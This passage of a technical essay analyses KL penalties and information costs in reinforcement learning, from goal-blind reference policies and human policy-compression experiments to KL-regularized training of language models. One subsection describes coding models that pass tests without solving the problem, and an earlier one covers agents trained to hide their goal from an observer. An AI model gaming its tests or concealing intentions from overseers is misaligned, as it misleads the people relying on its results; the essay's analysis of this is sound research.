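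CLAC approximates the state-blind average with a single Gaussian. If the true average has another shape, the penalty exceeds I(S;A) by the KL divergence from the true average to the Gaussian. Malloy and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts λ to reach a chosen amount of mutual information. The trained policy's mutual information then mainly reflects a setting the engineer chose, as with SAC's target entropy.

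### A reference that sees the state but not the goal

If the reference policy does not depend on the state, the penalty still applies to much behaviour that is unrelated to the agent's current goal. A walking robot, for example, has to move its legs differently as its posture changes, wherever it is going. To avoid penalizing these adjustments, a designer can condition the reference on the state s, such as the robot's posture, but not on the goal g.

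Let π(a|s,g) be the policy, and let π̄(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g) be its goal-blind average, which weights each goal by how often the agent has it when in state s. Within each state, the earlier proof applies with goals in place of states. Averaging over the states and goals that the policy encounters gives

E[KL(π(·|s,g)‖π0(·|s))] = I(A;G|S) + E[KL(π̄(·|s)‖π0(·|s))].

The first term on the right is the conditional mutual information between action and goal, which measures, in nats, how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action once the state is known. The second is the mismatch between the reference and the goal-blind average, and it cannot be negative. The average KL divergence is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* also derives this bound. A low average KL shows that the goal has little influence on the action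 given the state, but a high one may come from a poor reference.

Consider a mouse that walks ten steps up a corridor and then turns toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and at each step the mouse can go forward, left or right. The same behaviour has very different costs, in nats, under four references:

| Reference | Ten forward steps | The turn | Total |
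|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.986 | 0.598 | 11.584 |
| Best reference that sees nothing | 0.953 | 2.591 | 3.544 |
| Best reference that sees only the mouse's position | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Best reference that sees position and cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row isolates the influence of the cheese. In the fourth row, the reference has the same information as the policy and copies the policy.

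The mismatch can be large if the reference cannot represent the goal-blind average. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an agent that should choose an action near −1 or +1, depending on whether a light is on. A reference without access to the light should have two peaks, but a single Gaussian has to spread across both. If the two cases are equally likely and the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mutual information between the light and the action is 0.693 nats, while the KL divergence from the policy to the best single Gaussian is 2.31 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises the divergence to 4.61 nats but does not increase the mutual information.

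Something similar may explain a result from the same paper. In a task where a simulated robot pushes a box to a target, the average KL divergence was 11.35 with a single-Gaussian reference and 2.64 with a more flexible one. The distribution of actions, averaged over goals, did have several peaks. But each reference was trained with its own policy, so the policies may also have differed in how much they used the goal.

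### What goal-blind references do in practice

*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* reports experiments with three simulated bodies: a ball, a four-legged walker and a humanoid with 21 actuators. The reference, called the default policy, learned alongside the main policy by imitating it. When rewards were rare and the body was complex, a default policy given only the body's posture and movement sped up learning considerably compared with standard entropy regularization. This default policy had little or no effect with the ball, or when rewards were frequent.

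The researchers also plotted the KL divergence as the four-legged walker went from one target to the next. It was low between targets, where the walker moved much as it would for any goal, and spiked near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern with the humanoid. The divergence rose when a new target appeared and fell once the humanoid settled into its new direction. These plots resemble the third row of the mouse table in that most of the divergence occurs where the goal changes what the agent should do.

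One control experiment suggests that the information bound alone doesn't explain the faster learning. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* reversed the two policies in the KL divergence and found no significant change in performance. The reversed divergence doesn't split into I(A;G|S) plus a mismatch, so the benefit seems to come from pulling the policy toward shared behaviour, whichever direction of the divergence is used.

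They also tested learned references on 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and similar environments, with 648 possible actions. Every learned reference outperformed a uniform one, even a reference that received no input and so could learn only overall action frequencies. That reference gave about 70% of its probability to moving forward and 10% to moving backward. Learning a reference brought no gain with a smaller set of actions that people had selected for usefulness.

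The reference policy's inputs affect which habits it learns. In one task from *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Many policies learned to walk to the target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. A reference given only information about the robot's body learned to wander. One that was also given information about the box learned to push it around, and this reference led to the fastest learning. Pushing the box in the usual way incurs almost no penalty under that reference, so the designer's choice of inputs determines whether box-pushing counts as a habit or as a response to the goal.

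### Hiding and revealing a goal

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses the goal-blind divergence to control what an onlooker can learn. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals carries a reward, and a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, with either a bonus or a penalty on the information her actions carry about the goal.

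On a 5 by 5 grid, the goals are in the top left and top right corners. Alice heads left or right at once with the bonus, but with the penalty she goes up as far as she can before turning. She reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps either way, so the difference in information comes from when she commits to a direction. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal, relative to Alice, when she hid it than when she revealed it.

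Alice can also give up some reward to hide her goal. In a second game, she could pick up a key that opened only one door or take a longer route to a master key that opened both. Without a penalty, she always took the short route, and Bob tied with her or beat her to the door nearly every time. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob tied with her or beat her well under half the time.

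The reference in these experiments weights each goal by its overall frequency, even in states that already reveal the goal, so a mismatch can remain. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and runs ten steps left or right, depending on which of two equally likely goals it has. After the first step, its position reveals the goal, so I(A;G|S) is 0.693 nats for the first step and zero for the rest. If the reference keeps weighting both goals equally, the penalty is 0.693 nats at every step, or 6.93 nats in total.

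### Counting information over whole histories

A reference policy with memory can use the agent's past behaviour to infer the goal. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best such reference mixes the policies for the different goals, weighting each by the probability that it produced the behaviour so far. The penalty for the goal's influence then shrinks as the behaviour reveals the goal. If the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on the goal, the total penalty over an episode is at most the information the episode gives about the goal, which cannot exceed the goal's entropy. With two equally likely goals, the limit is 0.693 nats, however long or difficult the task.

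Directed information also takes account of the past, but it measures the flow from the environment to the agent. Tiomkin and Tishby give the agent a memory of its previous state and action, and count only what the new state adds to them. Each step contributes

I(S_{t+1}; A_{t+1} | S_t, A_t),

which is the average KL divergence from the policy to a reference that knows the previous state and action but not the new state. The total obeys a Bellman equation, as Rubin, Shamir and Tishby's control information does, so one can combine it with value. Tiomkin and Tishby use the combination to ask what rate of information an agent needs in order to achieve the highest possible value.

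This quantity depends on surprise, so every term is zero in a deterministic environment, where the previous state and action determine the new state. A mouse that first sees the cheese when it reaches the junction has a directed information of 0.193 nats for its turn. If it could see the cheese all the way up the corridor, the turn would contribute nothing, although the mouse would behave the same way and the cheese would influence it just as much.

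Tishby and Polani include the environment's contribution in "information-to-go", the number of bits needed to specify all the future states and actions that follow a given state and action, relative to some prior expectation. They motivate it by treating a sequence of decisions as a code. A junction with many exits can be treated as a roundabout where the agent repeatedly chooses between leaving and going on, so a route through a maze becomes a string of binary choices. The length of the shortest string that leads from one place to another is the "decision complexity" of that trip.

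At each step, information-to-go includes the information the agent needs to select its action and the information in the environment's response. Tishby and Polani note that for discrete states and actions, the total can be thought of as the entropy of the future given the present. In that case, pulling a lever that leads to one of two rooms with equal probability adds 0.693 nats, even if it is the agent's only lever. The total therefore depends on both the agent and its environment, and only the first part measures the information the policy needs.

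## What is the information cost a cost of?

A policy's information cost, measured in nats, depends on the choice of reference. It measures a resource only if a system with a higher information cost uses more of something, such as time, energy or the capacity of a communication link. Whether it does depends on how the system produces its actions.

### Search effort

Rejection sampling turns a reference policy π0 into a soft-optimal policy π by drawing actions from π0 until one is accepted. Each action is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest available reward. The accepted actions follow π exactly, and the average number of draws is the largest value of π(a|s)/π0(a|s).

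Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and the reference is a coin toss. The test accepts every draw toward the cheese and a quarter of the draws away from it, so it accepts 0.625 of all draws, and the mouse needs 1/0.625 = 1.6 draws on average. In the model with optimality variables, 0.625 was a probability assigned to a dummy variable, but here it is an acceptance rate that one could measure by counting draws.

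The KL divergence sets a lower bound on this effort. It is the average of ln(π/π0) over the policy's own actions, and an average can't exceed the maximum, so the expected number of draws is at least exp(KL). For the mouse that is 1.21. The bound can be far too low, as the last row of this table shows:

| Policy, against a uniform reference | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
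| Coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.193 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Always toward the cheese | 0.693 | 2 | 2 |
| One of 1,000 actions 10% of the time, the rest equally often | 0.367 | 1.44 | 100 |

In the last case, the sampler has to reject about 99% of the ordinary actions it draws for the favoured one to come up often enough. This policy has a lower information cost than the perfect mouse's but needs 50 times as many draws.

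The effort also depends on how the system organizes the search. Suppose the mouse makes ten such turns in a row, each with its own piece of cheese. If it settles each turn before moving on, it needs 16 draws on average. If it draws whole routes and accepts or rejects them, it needs an average of 1.6^10, or about 110 routes. Both methods produce the same policy, with a total information cost of 1.93 nats. When early turns affect later ones, searching step by step also requires the soft values of the next states, and the number of draws doesn't include the work of computing them.

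Grau-Moya and colleagues mention that a process that draws a limited number of samples can implement a decision-maker with a KL limit. But the number of samples measures effort only if the system actually samples this way. A mouse that computed both probabilities and then sampled once would do the same work at any λ above zero.

### A channel between sensor and actuator

The nats have a more literal meaning if a channel of limited capacity connects what an agent senses to what it does. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) models bounded agents this way. For an agent without memory, each step is a rate–distortion problem, with expected future cost as the distortion. The model also covers agents with memory, because one can treat the memory as part of the outside world, which the agent reads with an extra sensor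 and writes with an extra actuator.

Such agents are hard to optimize. The agent can't use information it doesn't attend to, and it has no reason to attend to information it doesn't use. An algorithm can therefore get stuck on a way of attending and a way of acting that are each best given the other, even though a different pair would do better. Fox also shows that the best policy sometimes alternates between several rules over time, while the best unchanging policy is unstable.

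A channel needs to carry only the mutual information I(S;A), which can be much lower than the information cost. For example, the mouse with a fixed habit of turning left needs no channel.

Even I(S;A) can understate what a channel has to carry. For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, I(S;A) is 0.278 bits per trial. Suppose the sensor can send only whole yes-or-no signals. It could send one on 60% of trials, on a schedule built into both the sensor and the mouse, and the mouse could choose at random on the others. The success rate would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the channel would carry 0.6 bits per trial, more than twice the mutual information. To get close to 0.278 bits, the sensor would have to encode long runs of trials together, but the mouse has to choose on each trial before the cheese locations for later trials are known.

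### Free energy

Ortega and Braun model deliberation thermodynamically, as a change of state in a physical system. The system starts with the distribution π0, the rewards change its energy levels, and it settles into a new distribution. If energy is the negative of reward and temperature is λ, the new distribution is the soft-optimal policy, and the soft value is the negative of the change in free energy. The correspondence is exact because the two optimization problems are the same. Ortega and Braun derive the trade-off from axioms that don't involve heat or work.

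Treating the nats as physical energy is an analogy. In physics, temperature fixes how much energy corresponds to a nat. Moving a device with two states of equal energy from even odds to odds of four to one takes at least 0.193 kT of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 8 × 10⁻²² joules. Brains and computers use many orders of magnitude more energy on a decision, so we can infer very little about their actual consumption from this minimum. Nothing in the derivation connects the mouse's λ of 1.44 units of reward per nat to its body temperature.

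The same mathematics also applies where the KL term does not measure processing. Grau-Moya and colleagues add a second KL term that measures how far an agent's beliefs about the environment depart from its Bayesian model. The sign of the term's coefficient determines whether the agent shifts its beliefs toward the best case or the worst. This term expresses limited trust in the model, but it has the same form in the free energy as the term for limited deliberation, so we can't tell from the formula alone which resource is limited.

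### Policy compression in people

Psychologists have tested whether people behave as if information about the state were costly. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, recruited 200 people online and asked them to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Lai and Gershman call I(S;A) "policy complexity" and suppose people maximize reward subject to a limit on policy complexity. The best policy then favours keys the person presses often across all the images. An ordinary softmax policy, which corresponds to a uniform reference, has no such bias.

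In one experiment, a single image appeared 60% of the time in some blocks. When people made mistakes on the other images, they chose the key for the frequent image slightly more often than an equally unrewarding alternative. In another, one key was a best response to every image, and two images also had a second key that was just as good, but people preferred the shared key. In the last experiment, when Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward both fell, and people pressed the commonly rewarded key more often when it was wrong.

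People with more complex policies also responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across the experiments. A standard reinforcement learning model and one with a separate working memory both predicted the opposite. Most participants fell short of the reward–complexity frontier, which is the value–information frontier with I(S;A) as the cost. Lai and Gershman attribute the shortfall to other errors and biases, possibly including motor habits.

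*An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism for the delays. It assumes that the brain stores states as codewords, with lengths set by an efficient code, and reads them at a constant number of bits per second. Response time is then a fixed motor delay plus an amount proportional to policy complexity.

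They tested this on 198 people, who responded to four images with pauses of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between trials. Blocks lasted three minutes, so with short pauses, a slow response took a larger share of the time per trial. As the theory predicts, people used simpler policies and responded faster when the pauses were short. In a second experiment, 99 people saw two, four or six images. Larger sets led to more complex policies and slower responses. A standard model in which the options race toward a threshold reproduced the increase in complexity but not the relationship between set size and response time.

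Policy complexity can't account for response times alone. In some of Lai and Gershman's conditions, complexity rose during learning while responses got faster. Their model therefore also makes response time depend on how uncertain the choice remains once the person has seen the image. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, propose counting this remaining uncertainty as part of the cost:

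I(S;A) + η H(A|S), with η between 0 and 1,

where H(A|S) is the average entropy of the action given the state. Under this formula, choosing at random costs more than always taking the same action, although I(S;A) is zero for both. It also sharpens the best policy. For the mouse with λ = 1.44, setting η to 0.5 squares the odds of going toward the cheese, from four to one to sixteen to one, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. The proposal is theoretical, and Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted it to data.

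### Does each bit cost the same?

A fixed λ gives every additional nat the same penalty. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) tested this assumption in four experiments with 97, 99, 153 and 119 participants. The experiments varied the pause between trials, the number of images or the size of the reward. Choices were close to the frontier in all of them. But people used less information than would have maximized their reward, even after allowing for the time that complex policies take.

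The researchers compared three explanations: no mental cost, a cost proportional to I(S;A), and a cost with an additional squared term. The version with the squared term predicted behaviour best in all four experiments. If the cost is θ₁I + θ₂I², one more bit adds about θ₁ + 2θ₂I, which rises with the amount of information a person already uses. No single λ would then describe the same person in an easy task and a demanding one. Liu and his coauthors point to a possible biological parallel, since neuroscience research suggests that the metabolic cost of sending information across synapses also rises faster than the amount sent.

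The form of this cost is less certain than the behavioural effects. The researchers preregistered their predictions about behaviour but not the cost models. In the fourth experiment, people could gain less than one cent in total by responding correctly in the low-reward block, so they should have ignored the images, but they didn't. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that a correct answer in this block felt worth 75% as much as one in the high-reward block, where the payment was 100 times larger.

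In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) distinguish policy complexity from the number of actions a person considers. They had 75 people respond to six images using seven keys, with time limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Each image had one correct key worth 1 point, and a "safe" key was always worth 0.2. With more time, people used more of the keys, had more complex policies and pressed the safe key less often.

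Both measures were associated with slower responses, but the separate effect of the number of keys was no longer statistically significant when Liu and Gershman counted the keys differently. This is some evidence against equating policy complexity with search effort, although the number of keys a person presses is only an indirect measure of how many they considered.

Most participants were again not far from the frontier, but 13 earned much less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. These 13 used six or seven keys but had low policy complexity. Liu and Gershman suggest that they may have learned the rewards poorly. Since researchers estimate I(S;A) from choices, confusion about the rewards can look like a limit on information. The effects of time limits and pauses are better evidence for a cost, because the experimenter changed the value of responding quickly. Even so, Lai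 and Gershman can't tell whether a person's policy complexity reflects their capacity or the effort they chose to make.

### MI-SARSA

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, carry these ideas over to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, modifies SARSA, a standard method that updates an action's value using the reward and the estimated value of the next action the agent takes. MI-SARSA also keeps a running average p(a) of how often the agent takes each action, and replaces the reward with

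r − λ ln( π(a|s)/p(a) ).

The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a separate temperature. This adds some randomness that the information penalty doesn't require. For a single decision, the updates can settle only where

π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(λ/(λ+τ)) exp(r(s,a)/(λ+τ)).

This policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty plus τ times the policy's entropy. It approaches the soft-optimal policy for the reference p as τ goes to zero. When τ is positive, it may not lie exactly on the frontier.

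Wu and Sims tested the algorithm on two grids. In an 8 by 8 version of Frozen Lake, the agent gets +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into a hole. In Cliff Walking, a 4 by 12 grid, it gets −100 for stepping off the cliff. Each step gives −1 in both. They varied λ from 0 to 5, with 50 training runs for each value. On both grids, more complex policies, meaning those that used more information about the agent's position, had higher returns.

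They also trained agents on a sequence of 20 related maps, with 100 episodes on each. The maps differed in their holes or in the monsters near the cliff. Performance dropped sharply at each change of map with a low λ, and less with a high λ, but the low-λ agents reached a higher return by the end of each map.

The robustness is partly due to agents having learned less before the change. Wu and Sims measure it by comparing performance in the first 20 episodes on a new map with the last 20 on the old one, so if an agent learned little on the old map, its performance can't drop much. At the highest values of λ, performance sometimes rose after a change. They explain that this doesn't necessarily indicate useful transfer, because these agents learned slowly and were still improving. The result is weaker than the one Malloy, Sims and colleagues reported for simulated robots, where agents with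 a fixed information penalty kept performing well after a change.

Wu and Sims predict reaction times by simulation. They define the reaction time in a state as a constant plus a scaled KL divergence from p to the policy there, with arbitrary values for the constant and the scale. The slowest predicted decisions are near the holes, near the goal and along the safe path above the cliff, where mistakes have serious consequences. The predicted times fall as λ rises because the divergence falls. Wu and Sims did not fit the model to human data, and they leave comparison with human reaction times to future work.

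### When the computation is fixed

A standard neural network does the same amount of computation for every action, whatever the KL divergence of its policy from the reference. Suppose the mouse is controlled by a small network with two inputs for the position of the cheese, 64 hidden units and two outputs. Each decision takes 2 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 256 multiplications in its layers. That number is the same whether the trained policy picks either action with equal probability, which has an information cost of zero, or always picks the correct one, which has an information cost of 0.693 nats. A KL penalty can add computation during training, because the program has to evaluate the reference as well as the policy.

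The amount of computation can also change while the nats stay the same. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese but can read a 200-digit number on the wall, and the cheese is on the left if the number has an even number of prime factors and on the right otherwise. If the two sides are equally likely, a mouse that always finds the cheese again has an information cost of 0.693 nats, but working out where the cheese is takes far more computation than looking at it. Lai and Gershman also distinguish the bits needed to encode and decode a policy from the data needed to learn it and the operations needed to run an algorithm. Planning with a model of the environment, for example, takes more operations than looking up stored values but doesn't necessarily produce a more complex policy.

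For an ordinary network, the information cost is a term in the training objective. It measures how much the network's behaviour differs from the reference, and it affects which policy training produces, but a finished network with a higher information cost doesn't use more of any resource.

The architecture can change this by imposing a real channel. Suppose the mouse's eyes connect to its legs through a single wire that carries one yes-or-no signal per decision and flips it 20% of the time. The wire's capacity is 0.193 nats per signal, so training could not get the mouse to the cheese more than 80% of the time when the two sides are equally likely. A designer could build a similar limit into a neural network by sending all its input through a narrow, noisy layer. I(S;A) could then never exceed the layer's capacity, although a policy that ignored the input would use none of it.

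## What does the KL penalty measure when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict a large body of existing text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning. The pretrained model usually serves as the reference policy during reinforcement learning, so the KL penalty measures how far the model has departed from its earlier behaviour. The divergence therefore depends on what the pretrained model could already do as well as on what the trained model does.

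### The pretrained model as a prior

For a prompt x, the model produces a response y and receives a reward r(x,y). The objective, averaged over prompts, is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)).

Papers on language models usually write β for the weight called λ here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one.

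We can treat the whole response as a single action, because the divergences at each token, averaged over the model's own responses, add up to the divergence between whole responses. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so conditioning on a high reward can't produce a policy that relies on luck, the way it did in the gamble example.

Suppose a model gives one of three responses to a prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and get 1. Without a penalty, any policy that never gives A is optimal, including one that always gives B. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives A 26.9% of the time, B 43.9% and C 29.2%. B and C keep their original ratio of three to two.

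In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the pretrained model is best understood as the prior, exp(r/λ) as the evidence, and the soft-optimal policy as the posterior, which training approximates by variational inference. Without the penalty, the model collapses onto the highest-scoring responses. Korbak et al. point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because we want a model to write more than the single best text.

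They also argue that matching the posterior matters more than maximizing reward. Reinforcement learning without a penalty degrades the model's text. Another method works about as well as the penalized version, even though it minimizes a different divergence from the same kind of target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. The argument was a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2022, but it is less convincing for verifiable rewards, where several later training recipes omit the penalty and still improve the model.

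The posterior describes only the soft-optimal policy. Any other policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is λ times its KL divergence from the posterior, so when λ is small, a policy can score close to the optimum and still be far from the posterior. If training stops 0.1 short of the best score, the policy is 0.1 nats from the posterior when λ = 1, but 10 nats from it when λ = 0.01. At λ = 0, the objective no longer defines a posterior.

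### The cost of passing a test

When a response either passes or fails, the cost has a simple formula. If the reference passes with probability p, the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can pass with probability μ is

κ(μ) = μ ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives this along with the λ that produces each success rate:

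1/λ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − p)/p).

As μ approaches one, the cost approaches −ln p.

| Reference's success rate | Nats to reach 90% | λ that gives 90% | Nats for certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 0.110 | 6.91 |
| 5% | 2.38 | 0.194 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.455 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0.105 |

The divergence measures how much training changed the model, so two models that always pass can have very different divergences even if they behave identically. A model that passed 5% of the time before training has a divergence of at least 3.0 nats, while one that passed 90% of the time may have a divergence of only 0.105 nats. If the reference already pursues the goal successfully, the divergence can be close to zero.

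The third column also shows why the same λ has different effects on different models. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead and calculating λ from it, which requires an estimate of how often the base model succeeds.

The formula for κ(μ) gives the smallest KL divergence possible at a given success rate, and a policy can diverge more without succeeding more often. In the three-response example, the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence gives B 60% of the time and C 40%, for 0.693 nats. Always giving B has a divergence of −ln 0.3 = 1.204 nats. Dropping C adds 0.511 nats without increasing the reward. In general, the KL divergence is κ(μ) plus the average divergence within the passing and failing groups, so a high value may reflect a loss of variety.

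Best-of-N sampling can produce the same policy without any training. It draws N responses and keeps the best, and its divergence from the base model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes in comparing the two approaches for image generators. With a perfect checker, a model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 draws to succeed 90% of the time. The resulting policy is 2.38 nats from the base model, as is a trained model that produces the same distribution in one draw. Both methods only reweight responses the base model can already produce. With a reward between 0 and 1, the KL penalty also prevents the optimal policy from making any response more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it is under the base model.

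The divergence is more closely related to effort during training. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio π†/π0, which is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs. It proves that, for a simple class of softmax models, the number of samples an algorithm must generate in the worst case is at least on the order of this coefficient or exp(R/λ), whichever is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward. When the trained model succeeds almost every time, the coefficient is about 1/p, where p is the original model's success rate. This is the exponential of the divergence in nats, and it equals 20 attempts when p is 5% and 1,000 when p is 0.1%. Training uses these attempts to find good responses, and the trained network doesn't have to repeat the search.

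### What counts as passing

The calculation treats all passing responses alike, including those that pass for the wrong reason. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the soft-optimal policy as a filter, because at every λ, responses with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference. For example, if a coding model solves a problem 4% of the time, and 1% of the time writes a program that passes the tests without solving it, then a model filtered to only passing responses cheats 20% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is 3.0 nats, the same as if all the passing programs solved the problem.

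Pooling results across problems can make filtering look as if it encourages cheating. For example, a model might solve an easy problem honestly half the time and never cheat on it, but solve a harder one honestly 1% of the time and pass by cheating 4% of the time. Across both problems, cheating makes up 7% of passing responses before training and 40% once every response passes. Cheating's share of the passing responses to each problem hasn't changed, but the harder problem now contributes half of them. *Wrong the Same Way* finds a smaller increase of this kind, 5.7 percentage points, in its own environment.

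### When λ is very small or zero

As λ falls toward zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches the filtered base model, which is the policy closest to the reference among those that always pass. At exactly zero, every policy that always passes scores as well as the filtered model, so the policy that training produces depends on the algorithm and the network.

Theoretical results differ on the outcome because they idealize training differently. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) treats each round as selecting successful responses and then fitting the model to them. Under certain conditions, this process leads to the closest successful policy that the model can represent, even without a penalty. In the three-response example, B and C would keep their ratio of three to two. The same is true if every update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

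Ordinary gradient steps behave differently. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The analysis groups similar responses together and omits the KL penalty. A gradient step changes the score of a common response more than that of a rare one, so the most common correct kind of response eventually takes over. B would reach a probability of one, with a KL divergence of 1.204 nats instead of 0.693. A kind of response that starts with zero probability never appears.

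A positive penalty doesn't always prevent this narrowing. Dymetman trained a small model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, with a reward for making the last token match the first. The base model succeeded about 35% of the time. In the trained model, each token's probability could depend only on the previous token, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. With λ = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, although the other six valid sequences had about 49% of the filtered model's probability. With λ = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

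The same small model could represent policies much closer to the filtered distribution, but they succeeded less often and so scored worse. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but it still collapsed at low λ because the early gradient steps favoured a few sequences. These experiments use only 27 possible sequences, so they show how the failure can happen but not how often it happens in large models.

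### The penalty in the objective and the distance a run covers

We can't tell from a recipe's λ how far the trained model ends up from its base. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 0.05 in all their penalized GRPO runs, but the final divergences ranged from 0.4 to 70.6 across two small models and three tasks. They measured KL(π0‖π), whereas the penalty uses KL(π‖π0). Dropping the penalty had little effect on the balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

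At the optimum for λ = 0.05 and a reward of 0 or 1, the divergence can't exceed 1/λ = 20 nats in either direction. The two runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, ended at 34.9 and 70.6. This comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues estimated the divergences from 100 examples. GRPO also normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which is at most about 0.5 for pass/fail rewards, so the division at least roughly doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty.

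A model trained without a KL penalty can also stay close to its base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* attributes this to the fact that training starts from the base model and developers rarely continue until it converges. We can still measure the KL divergence between the two models, but training had no λ that set a trade-off between reward and divergence.

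Recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the penalty but adjusts its strength by domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty for a practical reason. The policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.
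- Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, uses no penalty toward a fixed reference model. The proposed method instead pulls the policy toward a teacher built from a copy of the model, and updates this copy when the policy has caught up.
- *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference.

The reported effects of dropping the penalty also vary. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which dropping the penalty improved performance, but finds that it does not help with problems that a model persistently fails to learn. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse. That penalty kept updates stable by pulling the policy toward the recent copy that had generated the training responses, so it did not measure distance from a pretrained model.

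Even when the penalty is present, its gradient may not match that of the KL divergence. Programs usually estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and GRPO uses ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π0/π is the ratio of the token's probabilities under the reference and the policy. For the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, this is 0.095 on a correct turn and 0.584 on a wrong one, which averages to the KL divergence of 0.193 nats. But an estimate with the right average can still have a biased gradient. DeepSeek's developers found that tokens much less likely under the policy than under the reference could produce very large, noisy updates. They corrected this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it.

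### Divergence and forgetting

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, these runs preserved older skills much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

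The amount of forgetting followed KL(π0‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. In a test that needed less compute, a small network was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then checked for how much it had forgotten about recognizing clothes. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

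An intervention in the digit task provides stronger evidence than these fits. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many labelings of the data were fully correct. When the researchers chose the one that diverged least from the base model, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The penalty, KL(π‖π0), averages over the trained model's responses, while Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor uses the opposite direction of the divergence and averages over the base model's. The two differ greatly when the trained model almost stops giving responses that were common in the base model. The following comparison assumes a reference that passes 5% of the time and a policy that only filters the reference's responses.

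| Trained model's success rate | KL(π‖π0), as in the penalty | KL(π0‖π), as in the forgetting studies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 99.9% | 2.98 | 6.36 |
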